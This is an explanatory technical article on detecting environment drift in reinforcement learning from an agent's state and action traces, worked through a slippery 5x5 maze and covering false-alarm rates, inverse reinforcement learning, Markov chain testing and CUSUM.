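# Detecting Environment Drift from a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Behaviour Traces

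## Agents, traces and drift

Environment drift, in reinforcement learning, is a change in the world a trained agent acts in, after its training ends. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward scores the result. Engineers have trained agents this way to play backgammon and Go, steer stratospheric balloons, and control tokamaks, which are experimental fusion reactors. In each of these projects, the agent stopped learning before it was put to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and object that the world keeps changing after the agent stops learning, as hardware ages, seasons turn and markets move.

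A fall in reward can reveal environment drift, but often nobody measures the reward any more. The drift then has to be detected from the agent's behaviour, meaning the situations it passes through and what it does in them. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) proposes a detector that uses only this behaviour. It compares records of behaviour much as a spelling checker compares two words.

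### The agent and its world

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which square a robot is standing on. In each state the agent chooses an action according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy chooses randomly according to these probabilities. A frozen policy no longer learns, so rewards cannot influence it.

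The environment's side of the exchange consists of the transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s, a)$. Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP),

$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Many authors add a distribution of starting states to the list.

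Lee and Shim's example is a small maze of 25 squares in five rows and five columns, labelled by row and then column, counting from zero. The agent starts at (0,0) in the top left corner and has to reach the goal at (3,4), where it receives a reward of 1. It receives nothing elsewhere. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. For example, an agent at (1,1) that tries to move right usually reaches (1,2) but sometimes slips to (0,1) or (2,1).

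Lee and Shim use these numbers and a discount factor of 0.9 to compute the best action in every square. If the agent never slips, these actions take it through eight squares. It starts at (0,0) and goes right along the top row to (0,3), down to (2,3), right to (2,4), and down to the goal at (3,4).

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
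| Row 1 | | | | 5 | |
| Row 2 | | | | 6 | 7 |
| Row 3 | | | | | 8 (goal) |
| Row 4 | | | | | |

The agent follows the optimal path only if all seven moves go as intended, which happens with probability $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$. So about four runs in five depart from that path, even though neither the policy nor the maze has changed. Some departures are slight. For example, an agent that slips down from (2,3) lands on (3,3) and then moves right into the goal, visiting eight squares, as on the optimal path.

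### What the observer has to work with

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's states, or of its states and actions, during one episode or stretch of operation. In the maze, an episode is one run from start to goal, and Lee and Shim record only the squares the agent visits. The observer also has baseline traces, recorded while the environment was known to be unchanged. The observer has no access to rewards, a simulator, a table of transition probabilities, or the agent's internals, such as its neural network's weights.

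Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, explain why rewards are often unavailable after deployment. An ordinary agent needs rewards only to learn. Once its policy is frozen, it can act without them, so whoever deploys it can omit the equipment that measured them. They cite robots trained to fold clothing, open doors and handle fluids. The robots work by sight, but computing their rewards took extra instruments in the room, including thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. The same problem arises with training in a simulator, where the reward may depend on internal variables that no sensor on the physical machine measures. Some agents that balance several objectives, the paper's main subject, are an exception because they need a running total of past rewards to choose their next action.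 They must keep receiving the reward, or a learned substitute for it, after deployment.

Rewards can also arrive too late or too rarely to be useful. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a Roomba robot vacuum, which can be tested and scored in every scenario at the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. Sometimes another party holds the rewards. A company that runs a third party's agent may receive a log of the agent's actions but not the score or the software behind it.

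How common this is remains unclear, and some prominent systems do keep receiving rewards after deployment. Behdin and colleagues describe Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which learns from the outcomes of its matches, and the code editor Cursor's completion tool, which learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor's cycle from deployment to the next batch of data takes one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent with a trustworthy reward should keep learning. Vamplew and Foale note that rewards also remain available after deployment in video games and online trading. A detector that works without rewards is much less useful in these settings.

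### What counts as drift

Suppose that recent traces look different from the baseline traces. Drift is one explanation among several, and the probability of a whole trace helps to sort them. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) it takes the form

$$P(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\tau$ is the trace and $P(s_0)$ is the probability of its starting state. The probability of the trace is $P(s_0)$ multiplied, for every step, by the chance that the policy picks the recorded action and the chance that this action leads to the recorded next state.

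Drift is a change in the environment's transition dynamics or reward function after training. Lee and Shim call this "model drift". In their maze, they change only the dynamics, which are the last factor in the product. If the intended move succeeded six times in ten instead of eight, the share of runs that keep to the optimal path would drop from 21% to about 3% ($0.6^7 \approx 0.028$).

A policy update changes the middle factor. If the agent's owner retrains it to go down the left-hand column first, its traces will look entirely new even though the floor is as slippery as before. The definitions in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) exclude differences that come only from such learning updates. An observer who cannot inspect the agent and has no assurance that its policy is frozen can conclude from a change in the traces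 only that the world or the agent has changed.

The first factor can change too. If half of the episodes began at (4,0), the agent would spend far more time in the bottom row, but the odds for a move from any given square would stay the same. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) counts both new starting states and new dynamics as distribution shift, but only new dynamics are drift in the sense above. In research on data streams, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. They separate "virtual" drift, in which inputs come from a new region but old inputs keep their correct answers, from "real" drift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. A new mix of starting states resembles virtual drift. An easy remedy in the maze is to compare traces that start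 at (0,0) with baseline traces that also start there.

A single odd episode is not drift either, because drift is a change in the odds, and detecting one takes a number of traces. In the unchanged maze, each move slips with probability 0.2, so the first three moves all slip in about eight episodes out of a thousand ($0.2^3 = 0.008$). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also excludes one-off deviations, such as outliers and noise, from drift.

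Real machines add complications that the maze leaves out. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing agents under altered conditions, classifies changes by where they enter: the dynamics, the agent's observations, its actions, its rewards, the timing of the control loop, or the appearance and meaning of the scene. A biased sensor changes what the agent perceives without changing how the world responds. A weak motor alters the agent's command before it takes effect, and in a log of commands and resulting states it may look just like a slippery floor. When Chen and colleagues applied several kinds of change to frozen policies in two simulated robot tasks, changes in the dynamics did the most damage. This is some reason to pay particular attention to dynamics changes, though two tasks are not many.

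Lee and Shim point out a conceptual problem with drift in an MDP, whose state is supposed to contain everything that affects what happens next. If the same action in the same state now has different outcome probabilities, something outside the state must have changed, so the state was incomplete all along. One could therefore treat drift as a hidden variable and use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent estimates what it cannot observe. Lee and Shim do not take this approach because it requires detailed knowledge of the dynamics and a lot of computation.

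### Sudden and gradual drift

Drift is sudden if the dynamics change at one moment, as when a part breaks, and gradual if the change takes many episodes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a drift by the number of samples that pass before the new regime is established. As an example of slow change, Behdin and colleagues describe an industrial robot arm that repeats one task in a seemingly constant environment while wear builds up in its joints and eventually reduces its accuracy.

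Some authors divide slow changes further. Cossu and colleagues use "gradual" only for a transition in which old and new conditions overlap, and call a change "incremental" when it passes through intermediate stages. In the maze, a gradual drift in this strict sense would mix episodes on the old floor with more and more episodes on a new one. In an incremental drift, the floor would get slightly more slippery with each episode. Earlier conditions can also return, as they do with the seasons.

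A slow drift can still become large. If an observer keeps replacing the baseline traces with recent ones, each week's traces will differ very little from those of the week before, and the comparison may never show a change that would be plain against the original baseline.

### Yardsticks for a detector

A detector can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. The false alarm rate per test, usually written $\alpha$, is the probability that one test raises an alarm in an unchanged environment. Lee and Shim use the customary 5%, counting a difference as significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed.

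For one test that sounds strict. A monitor, however, repeats its test for as long as the agent runs. Let $m$ be the average number of tests up to and including the first false alarm. The first test takes place in any case. With probability 0.95 it raises no alarm, and the observer is back at the beginning with an average of $m$ tests still to go. Hence

$$m = 1 + 0.95\,m, \qquad 0.05\,m = 1, \qquad m = 20.$$

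A test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ gives a false alarm once every $1/\alpha$ tests on average, so a 5% rate gives one every 20 tests. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control (the charts factories use to monitor production), applies the same rule to the usual limits of three standard deviations. With those limits, $\alpha$ is 0.0027, and a false alarm occurs about once in 370 data points.

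One false alarm in 20 tests is only an average, and the chance of at least one passes one half at the fourteenth test. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which is not quite true if the observer compares every new batch of traces with the same baseline. If that baseline is unrepresentative, false alarms will occur much more often than once in 20 tests, and the observer has no easy way to tell that the baseline is at fault.

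The mean time to false alarm is how long a monitor runs on average before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) defines the false alarm rate as the reciprocal of this time, so it is a rate per unit of time, not per test. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a monitor that tests every 1,000 episodes raises a false alarm every 20,000 episodes on average, while one that tests every 10 episodes raises one every 200.

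Detection delay is the number of steps or episodes between a change and the first alarm after it. Requiring more evidence before an alarm, for instance by raising the threshold on a running sum such as CUSUM, increases the mean time to false alarm but also lengthens the detection delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate the delay with a stream of random numbers whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th observation. The change is not visible in a plot of the data. A detector that is optimal under their assumptions, and that knows both distributions in advance, raises its alarm at about the 1,000th observation, a delay of about 500 observations.

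Experiments with a fixed set of test cases, some with drift and some without, mostly report other measures. Recall is the share of real changes that the detector catches, and precision the share of its alarms that are right. With $TP$ for correct alarms, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed changes,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

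One of Lee and Shim's measures detects five of eight changes with no false alarms, which gives it a recall of 0.625, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.77.

A detector's precision depends on how common drift is among the test cases. Lee and Shim use eight cases with drift and ten without, but in service a change may be rare. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5%, and only ten of 1,000 tests follow a real change. It would detect nine of the ten changes and give about 50 false alarms in the other 990 tests, so its precision would be roughly 15%. If half the tests followed a real change, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%.

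## What a trace can and cannot reveal

The formula for the probability of a trace also shows which changes an observer can hope to detect. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\tau) = \log P(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The formula for the probability of a trace has no reward term. The same is true of the formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), which studies environments whose reward changes over time. A change in the reward can therefore alter the traces only by first altering the policy.

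A change in the dynamics can affect traces directly, but only if it alters the result of an action that the agent takes in a state it visits. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* therefore goes too far when it concludes that, if the policy and the starting states stay the same, any change in the dynamics affects the distribution of traces. In Lee and Shim's maze, the agent can stand on 24 squares before it reaches the goal and can try four actions on each, which makes 96 combinations. Its deterministic policy uses only 24 of them, so traces carry no information about the other three quarters while the policy stays the same. On (0,0), for example, the agent always tries to move right, so a change in what happens when it tries to move down from there would never show. Lee and Shim also test a stochastic policy, which gives every action some chance, so all 96 combinations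 would eventually appear in the traces.

Suppose an observer knew both the old dynamics $P_0$ and the new dynamics $P_1$. The best evidence for a change would be the ratio of the trace's two probabilities, in which the terms for the policy and the starting state cancel:

$$\log\frac{P_1(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{P_1(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

Averaged over episodes in the changed environment, this evidence comes to

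$$\sum_{s,a} N(s,a)\; D\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

per episode. Here $N(s,a)$ is the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. So a change is easy to detect if it is large and the agent often runs into it.

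### A slippery path and a forgotten corner

If the whole floor becomes more slippery, so that a move goes as intended with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the share of episodes that keep to the optimal path falls from 21% to about 8%. Every move of every episode provides some evidence of the change, so an observer would have little trouble detecting it.

A change on square (4,0), in the bottom left corner, is almost invisible. The policy tries to move right on every square of the first three columns, so the agent never returns to column 0 once it has left it. It can reach (4,0) only by slipping all the way down column 0. Four downward slips in a row have a probability of $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. The true figure is slightly higher, because the agent can also bump into the top wall, or slip up and then down again, on the way. Let $h_i$ be the probability of ever reaching (4,0) from row $i$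 of column 0, and suppose that an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Then

$$h_0 = 0.1h_0 + 0.1h_1, \quad h_1 = 0.1h_0 + 0.1h_2, \quad h_2 = 0.1h_1 + 0.1h_3, \quad h_3 = 0.1h_2 + 0.1.$$

The solution is $h_0 = 1/8721$, so the agent reaches (4,0) in about one of every 8,721 episodes. Lee and Shim generate 1,000 episodes, which would give about an 11% chance of seeing the agent there even once. Seeing it there in 50 different episodes would take about 436,000 episodes on average. The same change on (0,0), where every episode starts, would produce evidence 8,721 times as fast.

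Missing a change that the agent rarely encounters is often harmless, because the change has little effect on average performance. It is dangerous if a single visit can do great damage. For example, if somebody removes the railing from a staircase at (4,0), a robot's earlier traces contain no warning before its first fall.

### A smaller reward and a moved goal

Now suppose the reward at the goal is 0.5 instead of 1. This is drift by the definition used so far, but a frozen policy still chooses the same action on every square. With the same slips, the traces would be identical square for square, so no amount of data would reveal the change. Even retraining would produce the same deterministic policy, because halving the only reward halves the value of every route and does not change how the routes rank.

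The change would matter more if the reward became negative, for example because the goal is a charging point that has begun to damage batteries. The frozen agent would keep going there, and its traces would still look normal.

A moved goal, by contrast, shows up in the traces because episodes end in a new place. If the goal moves to (2,4), one square before the old one on the optimal path, most traces will stop there. Ending an episode is part of how the environment responds to the agent's move, so this is a change in the dynamics that happens to accompany a change in the reward.

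*Sample Efficient Experience Replay* instead uses rewards to detect changes in the dynamics. Its detector trains a classifier to distinguish recent reward sequences from slightly older ones, on the grounds that new dynamics produce new traces and therefore new rewards. In the maze, this would discard most of the information in a trace. Every move before the last gives zero reward, so the reward sequence shows only how many moves the episode took.

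### A new policy that looks like a new world

Retraining can change the traces a lot without making the agent noticeably better or worse. Lee and Shim calculate a value of 0.52 for the square to the right of the start and 0.51 for the square below the start, so an agent that first moves down is nearly as good as one that first moves right.

An observer who records only states cannot separate such an update from drift. As Lee and Shim note, a fixed policy and the dynamics combine into a single set of probabilities for moving from one state to the next,

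$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Traces of states depend only on these combined probabilities and the starting states, so any two pairs of policy and dynamics with the same combined probabilities produce the same traces.

For example, on the old floor the agent always tries to move right from square (1,1), and in 1,000 visits it reaches (1,2) about 800 times. Suppose the floor changes so that the agent, still always trying to move right, succeeds only 660 times, slips up 160 times and down 160 times, and moves backwards 20 times. Suppose instead that the floor stays the same, but a new policy tries to move right on 80% of visits, up on 10% and down on 10%. The expected number of arrivals at each neighbouring square is the same in both cases.

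| Expected outcomes of 1,000 visits to (1,1) | To (1,2) | To (0,1) | To (2,1) | To (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: right 1,000 times | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New floor: right 1,000 times | 660 | 160 | 160 | 20 |
| New policy: right 800 times | 640 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| New policy: up 100 times | 10 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| New policy: down 100 times | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| New policy: all actions together | 660 | 160 | 160 | 20 |

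Recording the actions solves the problem. The observer can select the visits on which the agent tried to move right and check where it ended up. The attempt succeeds 66% of the time on the new floor, but still 80% of the time (640 out of 800) under the new policy. In general, comparing next states within each state-action pair removes the effect of the policy and leaves only the dynamics.

This works only for combinations that occur both before and after the change. The baseline contains no attempts to move up or down from (1,1), so the observer has nothing to compare the new attempts with. In research on data streams, Cossu and colleagues call virtual drift "expansionary" when inputs come from a region that the earlier data did not cover, and "zoom-in" when inputs concentrate on a region that the earlier data covered only thinly. A retrained agent that spends its time near (4,0) would produce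 zoom-in drift, because the baseline has so few records from that corner. In both cases, a detector with too few baseline records may raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

The comparison also requires that the recorded state include everything that affects the outcome. Suppose a robot slips more often when it moves fast, and its log records its position but not its speed. A new policy that makes the robot move faster would then raise the odds of slipping for the same position and command, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the floor had changed.

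### What "without a model" can mean

Lee and Shim describe their method as independent of any model of the environment. At minimum, this means the observer has no simulator or table of transition probabilities. Their maze experiment does not quite meet even this condition, because they use the known transition probabilities to calculate the best policy and the optimal path, and then compare every episode with that path. The observer could use the most common trace instead, since about 210 of 1,000 baseline episodes would follow the optimal path, while each of the next most common traces would occur only about 26 times.

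A stricter reading also forbids learning the dynamics from the traces, for instance by training a neural network to predict the next state, as model-based monitors do. The strictest reading forbids even a table of counts. If $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took that action there, then

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

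is an estimate of the transition dynamics. A table of such counts is therefore already a simple model, and the comparison that separated the new floor from the new policy depends on one.

In the maze, this model needs only 72 counts, because the policy uses 24 combinations of state and action, each with three possible outcomes. A robot with a camera is harder to model because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) dealt with this in recordings of robot arms by sorting the camera images into 2,048 groups and treating each group as one state. Even then, about a quarter of the states in an average recording occurred only once in it.

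Comparing whole traces by edit distance needs no such counts, so it can satisfy the strictest reading. However, a method that uses only the sequence of states cannot distinguish a slippery floor from a retrained agent. This is not a problem in the maze, because Lee and Shim keep the policy fixed, but it becomes one in their second experiment, on the pole-balancing task CartPole, if the agent is retrained between conditions.

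Insisting on the strictest reading seems pointless where counting is easy. An observer in the field usually has no model to start from, but can build a small one from the baseline traces.

### When somebody adapts to a new reward

A changed reward shows in the traces if whoever chooses the actions responds to it. An agent that is still learning will gradually shift towards actions that now bring more reward, and so will a human operator. After a bad flood, for example, a dam operator may keep the reservoir lower than before because preventing another flood has become more important than storing water for the summer.

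An agent that uses in-context reinforcement learning can adapt while its neural network's weights stay fixed. It receives a record of recent experience as part of its input and adjusts its choices accordingly, so if the record includes rewards, a change in reward can change its policy. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists a changed reward and a changed behaviour policy as separate sources of non-stationarity, and notes that deployed systems often face several forms of change at once.

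In all these cases the observer sees a new policy, as they would if the owner had retrained the agent for some other reason. Connecting the new behaviour to a new reward requires inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Shehab and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks from A to B. It may like B, or it may dislike A. They make the ambiguity precise for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For any policy $\pi_t$ that gives every action some chance, all the rewards that make it optimal have the form

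$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states $s'$. The function $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at time $t$, and one can choose it freely, except that it has to be zero when the episode is over.

The choice of $\nu$ makes no difference to the agent's behaviour because its effects on the reward cancel. Raising $\nu$ by 1 for one square at one step after the start of the episode adds 1 to the reward for every action taken there at that step. It also lowers the reward for every action that might lead there, by exactly the discounted value of the extra reward the agent can expect on arrival. The agent therefore has no reason to behave differently. In a grid of 25 squares with episodes of 50 steps, $\nu$ has one value for each square and step, so the behaviour leaves 1,250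 numbers undetermined.

If the reward may differ at every step, an observer looking for a change in the reward can always construct a changing one that explains the agent's behaviour, even when the real reward never changed.

Some kinds of behaviour narrow the range of rewards that could explain a trace. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that observing additional, less skilled experts can shrink the set of rewards compatible with one optimal expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that someone who is still learning can be more informative than someone whose behaviour is settled, because rewards that lead to the same settled behaviour can produce different behaviour during learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) applies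 this idea to artificial agents. Its method imitates the agent's successive policies from recorded states and actions, then trains a neural network on these imitations to estimate the reward. It worked on simple motion-planning problems. A frozen agent's traces lack this extra information because its policy never changes.

### Finding the moment of change

Shehab and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that rewards change rarely and looking for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward could explain the policy. When no constant reward fits, it records a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that this procedure finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. The algorithm requires the transition probabilities as an input.

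The test used a windy grid of 25 squares, with episodes of 50 steps and five reward changes at random moments. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from traces, it needed a very large number of them. The results below are averages over ten reward functions. The agreement score compares the inferred stretches between reward changes with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

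| Traces | Switches found, out of 5 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm needs so many traces because it estimates a separate policy for each of the 50 time steps. At the 99.99% confidence level Shehab and colleagues use, their error bound requires about 49,500 visits to the same square at the same time step to estimate the probability of one action to within 0.01. If the agent visited all 25 squares equally often, that would take about 1.2 million traces. With too little data the algorithm misses switches, but it never found more switches than there were.

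The setup also assumes that the changes occur at the same five moments in all these episodes. Someone monitoring one robot sees a change of reward once and cannot replay it. For that kind of monitoring, the experiment mainly demonstrates how hard the problem is without further assumptions.

Other methods need less information because they assume more or accept a rougher answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) divides a single trace from a simulated game of snake into segments and estimates a reward for each, without requiring the player's policy in every state. This took about 9 milliseconds per segment and 432 milliseconds in total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an estimator that tracks a reward with sudden jumps. The estimator updates in steps of constant size so that new observations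 never lose their influence, but it requires observing agents that are still learning by gradient steps.

### Ten mice in a labyrinth

Real recordings are also harder to interpret because the true reward is unknown. Sheng and colleagues applied their method, PRISM, to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had explored a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. One of the labyrinth's 127 positions supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. After a mouse drank, the water port therefore offered it no reward until the 90 seconds had passed. An agent with a frozen policy might keep trying the port, but a mouse can go elsewhere, and its path then contains evidence of the change.

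The data consist of 238 traces of 500 steps each. PRISM assumes that a mouse pursues one of a small number of goals at any moment, each with its own reward function and resulting policy. A small neural network reads the trace up to the present step and gives each goal $k$ a weight $f_k$. The method then combines this weight with the probability that a mouse pursuing that goal would have made the observed move:

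$$w_k = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a mouse's three possible goals start with equal weights, and the turn we observe has a probability of 0.8 if the mouse is seeking water, 0.1 if it is going home and 0.3 if it is exploring. The probability that it is seeking water is then $0.8/1.2$, or 67%. PRISM alternates between calculating these probabilities for every step and re-estimating the rewards and the network, until the results settle. A change of goal appears in the trace where the most probable goal changes.

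With three goals, the method found one reward that leads towards the water, one that leads back to the entrance, and one without a clear destination, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as exploration. Switches between these rewards coincided with visits to the water port and the entrance. On traces not used for fitting, the log-likelihood of the mice's moves was −0.65, compared with −0.87 for the same model with one reward and −0.73 for an earlier method with switching rewards. If these are averages per move, the three-goal model gave the actual move a typical probability of about 52%, and the one-goal model about 42%.

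This is good evidence that a single constant reward does not describe the mice well, but weaker evidence that they have exactly three goals. The fit kept improving with four, five and six goals, and Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the task has two obvious events and an earlier study had also used three. They also penalised rapid switching between goals in the mouse analysis only, so the tidy segments come partly from the method.

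In an artificial grid where the true goals were known, PRISM tracked an agent's hidden "frustration counter" and detected when the agent gave up. Its reward estimates were less consistently successful than claimed in the paper. For the goal-seeking phase, a simpler method with a single reward had an error of 2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

PRISM in its present form cannot monitor an agent live, because it needs the complete traces before it starts. It also needs the transition probabilities, known or estimated, and treats them as fixed. If somebody blocked a corridor and the observer kept using the old map, the mice's detours would look like a new dislike of that corridor. Before inferring a change in the reward, an observer therefore has to check that the dynamics have stayed the same, by comparing the next states that follow the same state and action at different times.

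## How many observations a detector needs

While the policy and the dynamics stay the same, the states in a trace form a Markov chain, a sequence with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. Detecting drift from states alone then means deciding whether these probabilities have changed. An observer can test for a change once, on a trace of fixed length (batch testing), or after every step, raising an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence (sequential detection).

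### One verdict on one long trace

*Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) began the study of how long a single trace must be to tell an unknown Markov chain from a known reference chain. No length is enough if the trace can never reach the states where the chains differ. In the paper's example, a walker moves at random among seven states but can never cross between states 1 to 4 and states 5 to 7. The reference chain directly links every pair of the first four states, while the unknown chain links them in a square without diagonals. A trace that starts in state 1 soon reveals the missing diagonals, but one that starts in state 5 can't reveal them because it never visits the first four states.

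Their test works for symmetric chains, in which a move from one state to another is as likely as the move back. Lee and Shim's maze does not fit, because the agent heads for the goal. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, need only a reference chain that is ergodic, which means that after enough steps it can be in any state, wherever it started. The maze qualifies if a new episode begins each time the agent reaches the goal. They prove that their test gives the right answer with high probability if the trace has a length of

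$$m = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\star}\,\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon^2},\; t_{\text{mix}}\right\}\right).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $m$ is the number of steps in the trace, and $d$ is the number of states.
- $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change the test has to detect. For each state, one compares the old and new probabilities of the next state and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. The size of the change is the largest such value at any state.
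- $\pi_\star$ is the share of its time that the reference chain spends in its least visited state, over the long run. It has nothing to do with the policy $\pi$.
- $t_{\text{mix}}$, the mixing time, is the number of steps until the starting state has little influence on where the chain is.
- $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor and logarithms.

The test counts the visits to each state and reports a change if any count differs from the expected number by more than half that number. For each state, it then lists the states that came directly after. Because the chain is Markov, the entries on this list are independent draws from one distribution, so an ordinary test for independent data can compare them with the reference probabilities. The unknown chain passes only if every state passes this comparison.

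An ordinary test of this kind needs about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ draws. If the agent visits a state once every thousand steps, the observer needs a thousand times as many steps as draws to test that state. The bound contains $1/\pi_\star$ because the least visited state takes the longest to supply enough draws.

In the maze this factor is very large, because the agent reaches the corner (4,0) in only one of 8,721 episodes, or about one step in 70,000. Suppose the chance of slipping rises from 0.1 to 0.15 on each side, so that a move goes as intended with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The change has size $\varepsilon = (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.1$, and $\sqrt{25}/0.1^2$ is 500 draws. Multiplying 500 by 70,000 gives a bound of roughly 35 million steps, before constants and logarithms. The mixing time, probably a few episodes, is too short to affect this. If the agent visited all 25 squares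 equally often, the bound would be 12,500 steps.

Wolfer and Kontorovich also give a sharper version for chains in which each state leads to only a few others. It replaces $\sqrt d/\pi_\star$ with the largest value, over all states $i$, of

$$\frac{1}{\pi(i)}\Big(\sum_j \bar M(i,j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the long-run share of time in state $i$ and $\bar M(i,j)$ is the reference probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. With outcomes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the bracketed part comes to about 1.5 instead of 5, and the requirement falls to about 10 million steps. They also construct chains for which every possible test needs about $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon^2\pi_\star)$ steps, so a cleverer method would not help in general.

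The traces must be this long for the guarantee to cover every state, including the corner the agent rarely visits. An observer who doesn't need that guarantee can test only the squares that the agent visits at least once in 100 steps, which reduces the requirement from 10 million steps to about 15,000.

The test also assumes that the reference probabilities are known. An observer with only baseline traces has to estimate them first, which takes more data than testing because the number of draws needed per state grows with $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. In the maze, the baseline would have to be about five times as long as the trace under test.

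### An alarm as soon as possible

A running machine needs a monitor that can raise an alarm at any step. The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For an agent with known old dynamics $P_0$ and known new dynamics $P_1$, the evidence $\ell_t$ from each step is again the logarithm of the ratio $P_1/P_0$ for the observed next state. It is positive if the new dynamics explain the step better. CUSUM adds up this evidence but never lets the sum fall below zero:

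$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t).$$

It raises an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Take the same change in the maze. An intended move contributes $\ln(0.7/0.8) = -0.134$, and a slip contributes $\ln(0.15/0.1) = 0.405$. The sum starts at 0, and an intended move leaves it there. A slip then raises it to 0.41, an intended move lowers it to 0.27, and another slip raises it to 0.68. On the old floor, slips are too rare to keep this up. The average contribution is −0.026 per step, so the sum keeps returning to zero. On the new floor, the average is

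$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.15}{0.1} \approx 0.028,$$

and the sum climbs. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one.

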